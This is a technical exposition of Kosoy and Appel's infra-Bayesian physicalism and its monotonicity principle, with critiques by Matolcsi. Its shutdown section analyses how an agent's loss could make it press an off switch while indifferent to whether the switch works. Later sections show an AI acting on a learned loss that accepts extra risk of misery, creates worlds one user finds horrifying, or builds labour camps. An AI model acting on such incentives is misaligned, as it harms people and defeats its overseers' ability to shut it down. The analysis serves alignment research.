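### How the agent scores a policy

Proposition 3.1 concerns the value of a whole belief. But the agent chooses what to do by comparing policies, and for each policy it uses only part of its belief.

A history is a record of past actions and observations, and a policy π assigns an action to every history. The agent's own code is one of the programs under consideration, so each computational universe y also assigns an action y(h) to every history h. To score π, the agent keeps only the contributions that put all their mass on pairs (y, α) compatible with π. The score is the largest expected loss among these contributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the lowest score. Kosoy and Appel define "compatible" in two ways.

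In Definition 1.4, the naive set consists of the pairs (y, α) with y(h) = π(h) for every history h. To work out what would happen if it followed π, the agent supposes that its code outputs what π prescribes on every possible input.

But somebody could run the agent's code on a history that never happened. The agent would then have false memories, and the naive set makes it responsible for what it does in that state. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent can't rely on its memory, so it can never learn anything with certainty. The same problem arises if the agent runs experiments on a computer that may return wrong answers.

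Definition 1.5 gives the fair set, which makes the agent responsible only for real histories. A pair (y, α) is in it if y(h) = π(h) for every real history h. A history h is real if it meets two conditions:

1. At every earlier step in h, all members of α agree that the agent's code outputs the action that h records.
2. At least one complete course of events that begins with h is consistent with y, which requires that the agent's computer has returned only correct results so far.

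The first condition means that the world ran the agent at every earlier step and that the agent did what it remembers doing. A false memory usually fails this condition because the world never ran the earlier steps or because the agent would have acted differently. Sleep and general anaesthesia do not violate it, because only the sequence of actions and observations counts, and that sequence continues from the same point when the agent wakes up.

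Kosoy and Appel call Definition 1.5 tentative. Their one result in its favour was that the fair set does not depend on what π would do on impossible histories, in which the agent remembers an action that π would not have taken. They hoped to justify the definition further by proving that agents that use it can learn. Kosoy expected at least simple guarantees. For example, if an experiment reveals which universe the agent is in and adds almost nothing to its loss, the agent should do about as well as if it had known this from the start.

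### Checking the argument against both definitions

The envelope argument moves mass from a pair (y, α) to a pair (y, α′) in which more computations are running. When the agent scores a policy, the argument works only if the new pair is still compatible with that policy. The compatibility check below is a deduction from Definitions 1.4 and 1.5, not a theorem of Kosoy and Appel.

With the naive set, compatibility depends only on y. Moving mass from α to α′ does not change y, so the new pair is compatible whenever the old one was. Proposition 3.1 then applies to every policy and every program, including the agent's own code.

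With the fair set, compatibility also depends on α, but only through what α determines about the agent's earlier actions. Suppose Q is a program unrelated to the agent, such as one that checks whether a large number is prime. Making Q run means removing from α every universe with a different output for Q. If α does not link Q's output to the agent's actions, the remaining universes contain the same combinations of actions as before. The same histories are therefore real and the pair stays compatible, so a wish that Q not run still has no effect.

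This would fail if Q were a simulation of the agent, because revealing Q's output would also reveal what the agent does. For this purpose, such a program counts as the agent's own code.

The agent's own code needs more care because shrinking α may settle more of the agent's earlier actions, which makes more histories real. Each new real history adds a requirement that the agent follow π there, so a pair that was compatible with π may stop being compatible. If it does, the envelope argument cannot move mass to that pair.

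This causes no difficulty for a loss that already obeys the principle. In the proof of Corollary 4.3, a result about translating Cartesian agents into physicalist ones, Kosoy multiplies the loss by 1 for pairs in the fair set and by 0 for all others. Enlarging α leaves fewer real histories, and therefore fewer requirements for a pair to meet, so this factor can change from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. If the loss is non-negative and obeys the principle, the product does too.

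A loss that breaks the principle can behave differently. Suppose the agent acts twice, choosing left or right each time. Nothing in the physical world depends on its code, and it has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own actions. Its loss is 1 if all three of these hold, and 0 otherwise:

- its first decision is running;
- the output of that decision is left;
- its code outputs right when it remembers having gone left.

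This loss breaks the principle. If the code's outputs are left and then right, the loss rises from 0 when nothing runs to 1 when the first decision runs.

With the fair set, the agent chooses the policy "left, then left" over "left, then right". Under "left, then right", the worst case is that the agent's code runs and follows the policy, so the score is 1. Under "left, then left", a loss of 1 would require the first decision to run and output left. The memory of having gone left would then be real, so the agent would have to follow its policy and go left again. A loss of 1 is therefore impossible, and the score is 0.

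Both policies score 1 when the envelope replaces the original loss. The envelope is 1 whenever the code's outputs are left and then right, even if nothing is running. If nothing is running, the memory of having gone left is not real, so the fair set for "left, then left" includes a universe in which the code would go right after that memory.

No loss that obeys the principle can distinguish these two policies under this hypothesis. For any such loss, the worst case is that nothing runs. The only real history is then the empty one, before the agent has done anything, and there both policies choose left. So with the fair set, a loss that breaks the principle can affect the agent's choice in a way that no loss obeying it can.

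This exception does not let the agent act on a simple wish not to run. The agent in this example has a preference about how it acts if it runs, and it plans for running because that is its worst case. Suppose instead that its loss is 1 whenever its first decision is running and 0 otherwise. For every policy, the fair set includes the case in which everything runs and the agent does what the policy prescribes, so every policy scores 1 and the wish does not affect which one the agent chooses.

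The two-room example is also safe, although R and G are both the agent's own code. The agent has no memory, so no earlier action can determine whether the red-room or green-room history is real. Both are real whatever α is, and the fair set is the same as the naive one.

The choice between the two sets seems to matter little in applications so far. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* reports that all its theorems hold with either set, and uses the naive one because it is simpler. However, those theorems don't cover the exception, because they concern the probability that the agent does *not* observe something, and losses built to obey the principle.

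### Two uses of the name

Kosoy and Appel used "monotonicity principle" in 2021 for the requirement on the loss function. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the same name for a property of the 2021 bridge transform, downward closure in α, which does not involve a loss function.

Proposition 3.1 connects the two, but only downward closure is a theorem. It describes the agent's beliefs, and removing it requires changing the bridge transform. The requirement on the loss is a convention that Kosoy and Appel adopted because, given the theorem, they saw no disadvantage in it. Dropping the convention alone would let a designer give the two-room agent the losses 4, 9, 1 and 6, but the agent would still act as if they were 9, 9, 6 and 6. For the original numbers to matter, the agent must be able to believe that R is not running. The 2025 work removes the principle by changing the bridge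 transform so that beliefs need not be downward closed in α.

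## Building loss functions that obey the principle

Most goals are not first written as losses that obey the monotonicity principle, so a designer who accepts the principle has to convert them. A Cartesian agent, for example, has a loss L(d) on destinies, where a destiny d is a complete record of its actions and observations up to a fixed final step. Kosoy and Appel turn such a loss into a function of y and α, first for an agent that cares only about its own experience and then for agents that care about other things.

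### The loss of a selfish agent

A selfish agent cares about which inputs the universe runs its own source code on. In the AXRP interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wants its code to run on an input in which it is taking a nice bath and eating tasty food. Two selfish agents with the same tastes but different code want different programs to run. If both instead wanted Alice to be happy, they would both want Alice's program to run.

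Definition 3.1 builds the selfish loss in three steps:

1. Collect the experienced histories. An experienced history is a real history, in the sense of Definition 1.5, followed by the agent's next action, provided that all members of α agree on that action.
2. Give each experienced history the loss of the worst destiny that begins with it.
3. Take the smallest of these numbers.

In symbols, with ha for a history h followed by an action a,

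Lphys(y, α) = min over experienced ha of (max over destinies d beginning with ha of L(d))

If the members of α disagree about an action, that decision is not running, so the agent never experiences it. A copy of the agent has one experienced history for each decision it makes. Only the longest can affect the minimum, because a shorter history has all the same continuations and possibly more, so its worst-case loss is at least as high. If the copy survives to the final step, its longest history is a complete destiny, and its loss is the Cartesian loss of that destiny.

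We can see that Lphys obeys the principle by shrinking α to a smaller set that still contains y. Universes that agreed before still agree, so every history that was experienced still is. Some disagreements may disappear, which adds experienced histories. The number that step 2 gives a history doesn't depend on α, so the minimum is over the same numbers as before and perhaps some extra ones, and it cannot rise.

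### Two copies in coloured rooms

Suppose an agent acts three times and makes an observation after each of its first two actions. It first sees whether its room is red or green, then feels whether the room is warm or cold. Its loss depends only on these observations.

| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Green | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose the universe runs one copy, which sees a red room, acts and dies. Death here means that nothing in the world depends on what the code would do next. The copy's loss could have been 0.1 or 0.8 if it had lived, so step 2 assigns it 0.8, and Lphys is 0.8.

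Now add a second copy, which sees a green room, finds it warm and lives to the final step.

| Experienced history | Losses still possible | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| first action | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| red room, second action | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| green room, second action | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| green room, warm, third action | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Lphys falls to 0.3, and the dead copy no longer makes any difference. Lphys would be 0.1 if the first copy had lived and found its room warm, and still 0.3 if it had lived and found the room cold.

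If the members of α differ even on the first action, the agent never runs, so there are no experienced histories and step 3 takes the minimum of an empty list. Kosoy and Appel don't say what the loss should be in this case. One option is the highest loss of any destiny, 0.8 in this example. This is the result of applying step 2 to an empty record, since every destiny begins with one. It is more useful than infinity, a common convention for the minimum of an empty list. Infinity would obey the principle, but every policy that left some chance of never running would then score infinity, and the agent could not choose between them.

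### Death and copying

Kosoy and Appel call Definition 3.1 somewhat arbitrary, but they don't say this about the principle behind it. So it matters whether each of a selfish agent's odd preferences comes from the principle or from the definition's formula.

If a loss is selfish, meaning that it depends only on which histories the agent experiences, the principle alone makes death at least as bad as any way of living on. Surviving adds experienced histories, which cannot raise the loss. Under the formula, death is exactly as bad as the worst continuation. Suppose an agent lives for at most ten years and its loss is the fraction of those years that are bad. If it dies after six good years, its loss is 0.4, the same as if it had lived four more bad years. A different formula could obey the principle and make death worse than those four years.

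An agent can lose its body without dying in this sense. If somebody destroys the machine running the agent and another machine resumes the code from the same history, the agent goes on having the experiences it would have had anyway.

The principle also implies that an additional copy never raises the loss, though it may leave the loss unchanged. Kosoy and Appel's statement that creating copies "must always be beneficial" is therefore too strong. Definition 3.1 produces many such ties because it counts only the best-off copy. If an agent has one copy with a loss of 0.3, adding a thousand copies with a loss of 0.8 does not change the agent's loss.

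This makes copying very different from chance. If a coin toss decides whether the agent gets a life with loss 0 or a life with loss 1, the expected loss is 0.5. If a duplicator instead creates one copy for each life, the loss is 0, because only the copy with the good life counts. The agent would therefore accept a guaranteed loss of up to 0.5 to replace the coin with the duplicator.

Under Kosoy's interpretation of quantum mechanics, only one branch exists in ordinary circumstances, so a coin toss does not create extra copies of the agent. Several copies appear only in exotic cases, such as an experiment that makes branches with different memories interfere, or a mind running on a quantum computer.

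A loss function doesn't have to use the best-off-copy rule. Kosoy has said that a sum over programs would also work, and that the minimum seemed less extreme. The losses 9, 7, 6 and 4 in the two-room example come from such a sum. The loss starts at 9, running R subtracts 2, and running G subtracts 3. If only the best-off copy counted, running both programs would give a loss of 6, the same as running G alone. The sum gives 4, so the copy in the red room still matters when there is also a copy in the green room.

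*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says in a footnote that the 2021 work counts only the best-off copy because of the monotonicity requirement. The requirement is looser than that, since the sum also satisfies it. It does rule out averaging over copies, because adding a copy with a loss of 0.8 to one with a loss of 0.3 would raise the average to 0.55. It also rules out counting only the worst-off copy. In the example with warm and cold rooms, the monotone envelope of that rule is 0.8 whatever happens, because it is always possible that a copy is running in a cold red room.

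### Shutdown

Kosoy and Appel observe that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. A copy that is switched off receives the loss of its worst continuation, and the designer cannot assign a low loss to being off, because being off is not an experience.

A partial way around this follows from Definition 3.1, although Kosoy and Appel do not propose it. The principle lets the loss depend on what the agent does. Suppose L(d) is 0 for every destiny in which somebody asks the agent to press its off switch and it does, and 1 for every destiny in which it refuses. Once the agent has pressed the switch, every continuation has a loss of 0, including the worst one. Dying at that point therefore does not increase the loss, and an agent that expects the request will plan to comply.

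But this only makes the agent want to press the switch. It doesn't care whether the switch works, and no selfish loss that obeys the principle could make it prefer a working switch to a broken one. If its other possible lives have losses above 0, it also has a reason to get somebody to ask.

### Caring about things the agent never observes

Definition 3.2 lets the loss depend on hidden states. For example, if an agent waters a plant in a sealed greenhouse it can never look into, the hidden state is the plant's condition. The designer supplies a transition program, which takes the current state, the agent's action and a choice by nature, such as the weather, and outputs the next state. The designer also supplies a rule for what the agent observes in each state, and a loss on complete records that include the states.

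A record is admissible if it meets three conditions:

1. Its visible part, consisting of actions and observations, is an experienced history.
2. Each observation is the one that the observation rule gives for the state.
3. Wherever one state follows another, all members of α agree that the transition program outputs the second from the first.

The loss then has the same form as before. Each admissible record gets the loss of its worst continuation, and the overall loss is the smallest of these values. The plant's survival can lower the loss only if the world runs both the agent and the transition program. A real plant can run the transition program if its condition depends on the program's output, and so can a computer simulating the greenhouse.

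Under the first condition, an admissible record cannot extend beyond the agent's own experience. If the agent dies, the record stops and the loss is calculated as if the worst had happened to the plant. An agent with this loss cares about things it never sees, but not about what happens to them after it dies.

Kosoy and Appel also describe a version in which the transition program does not take the agent's action as an input. The agent then influences the plant only through correlations in its beliefs. For example, the agent's hypothesis may imply that the world runs different transitions if the agent's code outputs "water" than if it outputs "wait".

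### Gliders

The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells, where each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. Definition 3.3 covers agents that care about such patterns, for example an agent that wants as many gliders as possible.

Here L assigns a loss to every complete history of the infinite grid, but the world will usually calculate only part of one. The definition therefore uses finite regions of space and time, with a state for every cell in the region. A region is admissible if it includes all the earlier cells that its later cells depend on and if, under every member of α, the rules of the game lead from those earlier states to the later ones. For example, including a cell at step two requires including a 3-by-3 block at step one and a 5-by-5 block at step zero.

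Each admissible region gets the loss of the worst complete history that matches it, and Lphys is again the smallest of these losses. For an agent that likes gliders, the worst matching history has no gliders outside the region, so the agent gets no credit for gliders that nothing has calculated. The list of regions is never empty, because a region with no cells is always admissible. Every history matches that empty region, so it gets the highest loss of any history, which is the value suggested above for a selfish agent that never runs.

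Under this definition, though, calculating one glider can lower the loss as much as calculating a thousand separately. The programs that calculate a cell take a block of states as input, not a position on the grid. Once the world has calculated one glider crossing a small region, the same program runs make admissible a much larger region that contains that glider in a thousand widely separated places. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this, but it follows from their definition and is another case of identical runs counting once. The states at step zero need no calculation, so gliders there count even if the world runs no programs. To give the agent any reason to have more calculated, the designer would need a loss that ignores step zero and rewards something that can't be obtained by calculating small regions separately, such as a large structure in which many gliders interact.

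### Diamonds and people

As with the paperclip maximiser described earlier, the designer of a diamond maximiser first has to choose a theory of physics. The designer could use classical physics and define diamond by its physical and chemical properties, or use non-relativistic quantum mechanics and define it by its molecular structure. The two definitions might cover the same stones in our universe but different ones in another. Kosoy and Appel think there is no right answer and that the designer is choosing what the agent will value.

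A theory of physics resembles a cellular automaton whose rules leave some things unspecified. Knightian uncertainty can represent these gaps, so the construction for gliders carries over. Kosoy and Appel left open how to handle stochastic theories, whose laws give only probabilities for what happens next.

They suggest that human preferences are not very different, since most of what people value involves other people and their relationships. A "theory of people" implicit in the human brain would take the place of physics. Kosoy told Filan that one could treat a whole society as a single computation, made up of its members and their interactions, and want the universe to run one kind of society rather than another.

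For agents like these, destroying everything they care about takes the place of death, and the principle makes it at least as bad as any other outcome. Further copies of the part of the world they care about take the place of further copies of the agent, and under the principle these copies are never harmful.

### Recovering the Cartesian loss

If an agent is separate from its environment, the physicalist theory ought to give the same answers as the Cartesian one. Corollary 4.3 states that, under certain conditions, it does so for a selfish agent.

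A Cartesian hypothesis W assigns each policy an ultracontribution over destinies. In the physicalist translation of W, the only programs are the agent's own code run on each possible history, so a computational universe y is a policy. The physical states are destinies. The physicalist hypothesis combines complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy with W.

For example, take an agent that goes left or right, sees red or green, and goes left or right again. It decides at the start and after each of the four combinations of first action and observation, so it has 2⁵ = 32 policies. The destiny "left, red, right" settles two of these five decisions, leaving 8 policies that fit. Proposition 4.1 implies that these 8 form the largest α that the bridge transform allows with this destiny. They agree on the two decisions the agent made and on no others, so the experienced histories are "left" and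 "left, red, right", and Lphys equals the Cartesian loss of the destiny. Smaller sets α are possible, but they cannot raise the loss, because Lphys obeys the principle.

Corollary 4.3 concludes that the physicalist score of a policy π is exactly the largest expected Cartesian loss that W allows under π. The two agents therefore rank all policies the same way. The result uses the fair set from Definition 1.5 and has two conditions:

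- W is causal, which means that an observation may depend on what the agent has done but not on what it would do in situations that never arise.
- Whatever W predicts that the agent will see on its computer is consistent with the agent's policy.

Together, these prevent the agent from using the computer to simulate itself in any situation it has not actually been through.

Corollary 4.5 extends the result to a computer that also runs programs unrelated to the agent. It also assumes that the outputs of these programs are not entangled with the agent's policy, and that the computer's reports match W's beliefs about those outputs. The bridge transform may leave it uncertain which of the other programs are running. Proposition 4.4 shows that the transform's result lies between two extremes, one in which all of them run and one in which none does. A selfish loss does not depend on them, so both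 extremes give the same score, which is again the Cartesian one.

The agreement can fail when the environment contains a predictor that simulates the agent. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's code on an observation of winning a prize to see what the agent would do, but the agent never actually wins the prize. The simulated win does not lower a Cartesian agent's loss. For a selfish physicalist agent, the simulation is another copy of the agent, and if that copy is the best-off, it determines the loss.

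Kosoy and Appel hoped the best-off-copy rule itself would repair this. If the predictor ends each simulation once it has its answer, the simulated copy dies early and gets the loss of its worst continuation, so it would usually not be the best-off copy. This requires the simulated history to have at least one bad continuation. If the prize guarantees a low loss whatever happens next, the simulated winner still counts. They also suggested a non-selfish loss that counts only the copies outside any simulation.

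## Simulated suffering and worlds worse than nothing

For an agent that cares about other people, the monotonicity principle means that its loss function cannot mark any program as one that should not run. Let program S simulate a person in agony and program H simulate a happy person. Suppose a designer thinks S is a thousand times as bad as H is good. The loss starts at 1, rises by 1,000 if S runs and falls by 1 if H runs. If the two outputs are not linked, the losses are:

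| What is running | Loss as written | Monotone envelope |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1,001 |
| only S | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| only H | 0 | 1,000 |
| both | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The envelope includes the penalty of 1,000 in every row, whether or not S runs. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which choice is best, so the penalty would have no effect on the choice even if it were a million.

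The agent can never rule out that S is already running unobserved. Kosoy told Filan that something finer than quantum fields might encode many suffering humans.

### Three choices about a sufferer

Suppose first that the agent finds a computer about to run S, and nothing else depends on whether S runs. The envelope is the same either way, so the agent has no reason to start or stop the program. Any small side effect therefore decides what the agent does. It would switch the computer off to save electricity it could use elsewhere, and would leave it on if reaching the switch took any effort it cared about.

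The agent therefore doesn't have to value suffering. It is indifferent to S, just as the agent in the two-room example was indifferent to the red room.

Suppose the computer can only run S and H together. The written loss is 1 if the computer stays off and 1,000 if it runs them, so the designer would leave it off. The agent assigns a loss of 1,001 to leaving it off and 1,000 to running them, so it turns the computer on. It would do so even if H were a single pleasant minute and S lasted for centuries. If the agent could run H alone, it would be indifferent between that and running both, and would choose whichever used fewer resources.

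In the third case, the sufferer is already alive, and the agent can treat the pain, do nothing or end the person's life. Let T be the rest of the life with treatment and U the rest of the life without it. These are runs on different inputs, so they count as different programs, and the principle does not rank "only T" against "only U". The agent may strongly prefer T, in which case it will relieve the pain if it can. But if the person dies, neither program runs, which under the principle is at least as bad as running only U. So if the agent can't relieve the pain, it will never prefer the person's death to the agony, and if the untreated life contains even one moment that the agent values, it will keep the person alive for that moment.

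If everything else that is running stays fixed, adding U is never worse than adding nothing, so an agent that prefers adding T to adding U must also prefer adding T to adding nothing. For example, if the loss is 8 for adding nothing, 7 for adding U and 3 for adding T, the agent would rather create an injured person and treat the injury than have no such person exist.

The agent need not want to injure healthy people, because a healthy life is a different program and its loss can be lower than 3. But if the healthy life is running anyway, the agent must want the treated patient to exist as well, unless it doesn't care how the patient is treated. Under the best-off-copy rule, it doesn't care. If a healthy person with a loss of 0 sets the total, neither adding a treated patient nor giving an untreated patient an anaesthetic lowers it. If the loss is instead a sum over programs, using the anaesthetic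 lowers it, but so does adding more patients.

### Why no world can count as worse than nothing

Suppose the universe has two parts with no causal contact. The first part leaves open the computational universes in a set α₁, and the second leaves open those in α₂. The whole universe leaves open only those in both sets, which form a subset of α₁. With the outputs held fixed, the loss for the whole universe is therefore never higher than the loss for the first part alone, even if the second part contains nothing but torture. As Kosoy put it, an agent that obeys the principle has no net-negative worlds.

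At the opposite extreme, a universe runs no programs. Then α is all of Γ, the largest possible set, and the loss is the highest that the given outputs allow. Destroying everything later would not make α all of Γ, because α describes a whole history, and programs that ran before the destruction still count as running. But given the same past, a future in which nothing more runs can never be better than one full of misery.

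The qualification "with the outputs held fixed" does little to avoid this conclusion. Leaving aside the agent's own code, suppose the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about what programs output. If nothing runs, it must consider the worst outputs as well as the worst α, so it assigns an empty universe the maximum value of its loss function, which other outcomes can at most equal. Kosoy likewise thought that the dependence on outputs did not change the overall picture.

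The agent can still prefer a peaceful world to a cruel one. Each world runs computations that the other does not, so neither set of manifest facts contains the other, and the loss may rank them in either order. But the agent cannot rank the cruel world below an empty one, or rank the two worlds together below the peaceful one alone.

Kosoy and Appel acknowledged in 2021 that preferences of this kind seem coherent and that humans arguably have them. About a year later, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every known solution "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". Kosoy still considered the theory the best available account of how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. By then Kosoy had also proposed PreDCA, later called Physicalist Superimitation, a way of aligning AI that depends on the theory.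 If an AI built this way acted on human values, the conflict would affect what happened to people.

### An AI that learns a user's loss

Kosoy and Appel had already estimated how much damage the principle might do. In their toy model, an AI learns the loss function of a user who cares about what happens in a cellular automaton. The AI then acts on the physicalist version of that loss, constructed in the same way as for an agent that likes gliders. Kosoy and Appel argued that in all probable scenarios the result would be close to the best possible for the user.

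They identified two kinds of mistake. To see both, suppose that the user rates outcomes as in the middle column below, that the world calculates every region that matters, and that no part of a history would score better by itself than the whole.

| What the world calculates | User's loss | AI's loss |
|---|---|---|
| a flourishing history | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | 5 | 10 |
| a miserable history | 8 | 8 |
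| the worst possible history | 10 | 10 |
| a flourishing and a miserable history, in separate worlds | 6 | 0 |

The AI's first mistake is to prefer the miserable history to destruction, although the user prefers destruction. This happens because, as in the glider example, a world that computes nothing gets the loss of the worst possible history. Kosoy and Appel replied that if misery and destruction are the only options left, something has probably gone terribly wrong already.

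That reply covers a forced choice between two disasters, but the same mistake can affect a choice between two plans that will probably go well. Suppose one plan has a 1% risk of destruction, another has a 1.2% risk of misery, and both otherwise lead to a flourishing history. The user's expected losses are 0.05 for the first plan and 0.096 for the second, so the user would choose the first. The AI's are 0.1 and 0.096, so it chooses the second. An AI that makes many such choices would repeatedly accept extra risk of misery to reduce the risk of destruction, even if nothing had gone wrong beforehand.

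The second mistake is that the AI ignores a miserable history in one world if another world has a flourishing one, because its loss is the smallest over all admissible regions. Kosoy and Appel thought the AI would usually have no incentive to create the miserable world, since doing so doesn't lower the loss.

They noted an exception in which the AI looks for a compromise between several users. Suppose Alice and Bob would each have a loss of 3 in a shared world, for a total of 6. The AI could instead create two disconnected worlds, one ideal for Alice and one ideal for Bob. Alice's world contains atrocities against Bob, who would give that world a loss of 9. But the AI takes the smaller of 9 and 0 as Bob's loss, so the two worlds have a total loss of 0 and look like a perfect compromise. The AI therefore has a strong incentive to create a world that one of its users would find horrifying.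 Any AI that serves more than one person could face such a choice.

Kosoy and Appel said that their estimate needed more careful analysis and that they could easily have overlooked other failures. They also thought the problem might be milder for an AI that imitates people instead of learning what they value.

### Does the cost of running suffering protect anyone?

Kosoy has suggested that an agent that does not dislike suffering might still avoid creating it, because computation uses resources. The accelerating expansion of our universe makes it effectively finite, so only a limited number of computations can ever run. If the agent values some of them, every other computation uses resources that could have gone to a valued one. Kosoy thinks an infinite universe would not change this much, because every computation would probably run there whatever the agent did, and the agent largely ignores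 such hypotheses.

Suppose the agent has resources for 100 different lives, and each happy life lowers its loss by 1. Replacing one happy life with a life of torture raises the loss by 1, so the agent won't do it. The loss rises only because the torture uses computing power that could have run a happy life. Replacing the happy life with a program that calculates digits of pi would raise the loss by the same amount if it used the same resources.

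David Matolcsi, a mathematician who spent about three months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy's mentorship, strongly rejects this defence in a critical review, which LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index lists under February 2023. One of Matolcsi's examples is an agent that forces everyone on Earth into labour camps so that it can build self-replicating space probes slightly sooner. Starting sooner lets the probes reach a larger part of the universe, which the agent fills with happy computations billions of years later.

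In the terms of the earlier example, suppose the camps take up the resources of one happy life and the extra territory provides room for two more. The agent's loss falls by 1, so it builds the camps. Scarcity is the reason the agent wants more territory, so it doesn't protect anyone here.

In Matolcsi's other example, an agent has already simulated the usual happy lives. Identical runs count once, so it has to find new ones. It might not yet have simulated the joy of rescuing someone from a torture chamber. The rescue has value and the torture before it carries no penalty, so the agent may run both. As in the injured patient example, valuing the rescue gives the agent a reason to want someone to rescue. The agent might even simulate the Marquis de Sade enjoying the torture.

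Matolcsi considered fixing this by treating the whole episode as one computation and giving it no value, so that the agent gains nothing from Sade's pleasure. But he doubted that anyone could foresee every such case. He said he would prefer a paperclip maximiser that killed everybody to an agent that cannot conceive of anything worse than non-existence.

Matolcsi's example works against a loss that adds up the value of separate programs, but not against every loss that obeys the principle, because a loss can also score larger wholes. In Kosoy and Appel's construction for hidden states, the loss applies to complete records of what the agent does and what happens to the world. A designer could give a record with labour camps a loss of 4 and a record without them a loss of 1, even if the camps eventually led to more happy people. The agent acts differently in the two records, so its code has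 different outputs, and the principle doesn't determine which record should be better. An agent with this loss would refuse to build the camps.

However, that construction counts only the best admissible record. If the extra territory provided enough computing power, the agent could build the camps and then simulate itself in a history that started with the probes already built. The simulated record would contain no camps and could have a loss of 0. That record would then determine the agent's total loss, so the agent would again have a reason to build the camps, which is another form of the mistake with separate worlds.

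The resource argument works when computing power is scarce and suffering has no use to the agent. An agent filling a finite universe with happy lives will leave out miserable ones if it gains nothing from them. The argument fails when suffering helps produce something worth more to the agent than the resources the suffering uses. It also fails when computing power would otherwise sit idle, because the suffering displaces nothing.

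It gives especially weak protection to people who are already suffering. A simulation of a million people in agony might use a trillionth of the agent's computing power. Shutting it down would free only that much, so the agent would leave it running if finding and stopping it took more computing power.

Kosoy told Matolcsi that such replies might easily be completely wrong, and did not present the argument as a sufficient safeguard. Kosoy also called the theory a research direction and said that nobody should build a powerful autonomous AI on its current assumptions.

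## Whether worst-case reasoning alone produces the principle

In a short 2023 companion to his *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi argued that even without physicalism, any agent that reasons from the worst case will ignore suffering, given a few assumptions he finds reasonable. His argument doesn't use the bridge transform, so if it is right, a better bridge transform would not be enough to remove the monotonicity principle.

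Matolcsi imagines offering the agent a deal. If it creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years, a child gets an ice cream. He argues that the agent accepts:

1. The agent assumes the worst about every place it has not observed. The inside of quarks, for example, might be full of copies of every possible kind of suffering, including this very torture.
2. The badness of identical suffering grows less than in proportion to the number of copies.
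3. One more copy of the torture therefore adds almost nothing to the suffering that the agent already assumes is there.
4. Hidden ice creams would be a good thing, so the agent assumes that there are none, and the child's ice cream keeps its full value.
5. The ice cream therefore outweighs the torture.

### The price of one more victim

The claim about copies is weaker than the physicalist rule that identical runs count once. Matolcsi would also accept a compromise in which badness grows with the square root or the logarithm of the number of copies.

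If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, n copies of a torture are √n times as bad as one. So 100,000,000 copies are 10,000 times as bad as one, and another copy raises this to about 10,000.00005. The extra victim adds about 0.00005 of the badness of a single copy.

Suppose the first torture is as bad as a million ice creams are good. With 100 million hidden copies, adding the extra victim is still as bad as 50 ice creams are good, so the agent turns down the deal. If there are more than 250 billion hidden copies, one ice cream outweighs the extra victim, and the agent accepts.

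This is only an approximate version of the monotonicity principle. The extra victim always adds some badness, so an agent with square-root badness would refuse to torture anyone for no benefit, whereas a physicalist agent would be exactly indifferent.

"Less than in proportion" must also mean that the average badness per copy falls towards zero. Suppose the first victim counts in full and every later one counts half. A thousand victims are then only about 500 times as bad as one, but each extra victim still takes half a million ice creams to offset, however many victims are hidden.

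One commenter on Matolcsi's post rejected discounting copies because it amounts to building a preference for novelty into the agent's goals. Such an agent would fill the universe with the best possible lives, then with progressively worse ones. Matolcsi preferred that outcome to a universe full of copies of one ideal life.

A large universe alone does not produce the bad deal. Suppose an ordinary Bayesian agent expects a trillion hidden copies of both the torture and the ice cream. If it discounts both by the square root, the torture is still a million times as bad as the ice cream is good. By contrast, a worst-case agent whose beliefs allow up to a trillion hidden copies of each assumes there are a trillion hidden tortures and no hidden ice creams.

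| Agent | Badness added by the torture | Value added by the ice cream | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.5 | 0.0000005 | refuses |
| worst-case | 0.5 | 1 | accepts |

Both columns are in units of one ice cream with no hidden copies. The worst-case rule therefore contributes something, since it makes the agent discount only the bad event.

### What the agent believes about hidden places

Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism leads to the principle only if one also assumes that the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. The physicalist theory makes this assumption. Kosoy and Appel wrote in 2021 that "any computation might be realized", because a finer description of the world could always reveal more. Kosoy conjectured that the mathematical properties behind this matter for learning, but said it is still unknown whether they are necessary.

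Kosoy's reply correctly identifies the assumption that the argument mostly depends on. The worst-case rule determines how an agent acts on a set of beliefs, but not what is in the set. Suppose the agent's beliefs allow at most 100 hidden copies of the torture. In the worst case there are 100, and one more victim raises the square root from 10 to about 10.05. That increase is equivalent to roughly 49,900 ice creams, so the agent refuses the deal while still reasoning from the worst case and discounting copies.

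The agent doesn't have to be confident that hidden suffering is limited. Suppose it assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that there are at most 100 hidden copies and 99% to the hypothesis that there are up to a trillion, and takes the worst case within each. The extra victim then adds a loss equivalent to about 0.01 × 49,900 + 0.99 × 0.5, or roughly 499 ice creams. Even a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the limited hypothesis would make the agent refuse in this example.

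A physicalist agent cannot avoid the problem by giving a small probability to a hypothesis that limits hidden suffering, because after the bridge transform it has no such hypothesis.

Matolcsi's argument also assumes that the agent cares about what happens inside quarks. A Cartesian agent's loss leaves out suffering that it never observes. The argument therefore applies to infra-Bayesian agents that care about unobserved events and whose beliefs put no useful limit on those events. Physicalist agents with unselfish goals fit this description, but other agents could too.

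Matolcsi can answer that other agents would tend to fit it as well. Infra-Bayesianism is attractive because a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. If a hypothesis leaves the inside of quarks open, it allows any amount of torture there. To exclude the torture, a hypothesis has to make a claim about every hidden place, and Matolcsi already suspects that useful infra-Bayesian hypotheses would need an infeasible amount of detail. But a limit on the number of hidden copies need not be detailed. Justifying the limit is the harder problem, since none of the agent's observations would support it.

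### What an agent can learn about the worst case

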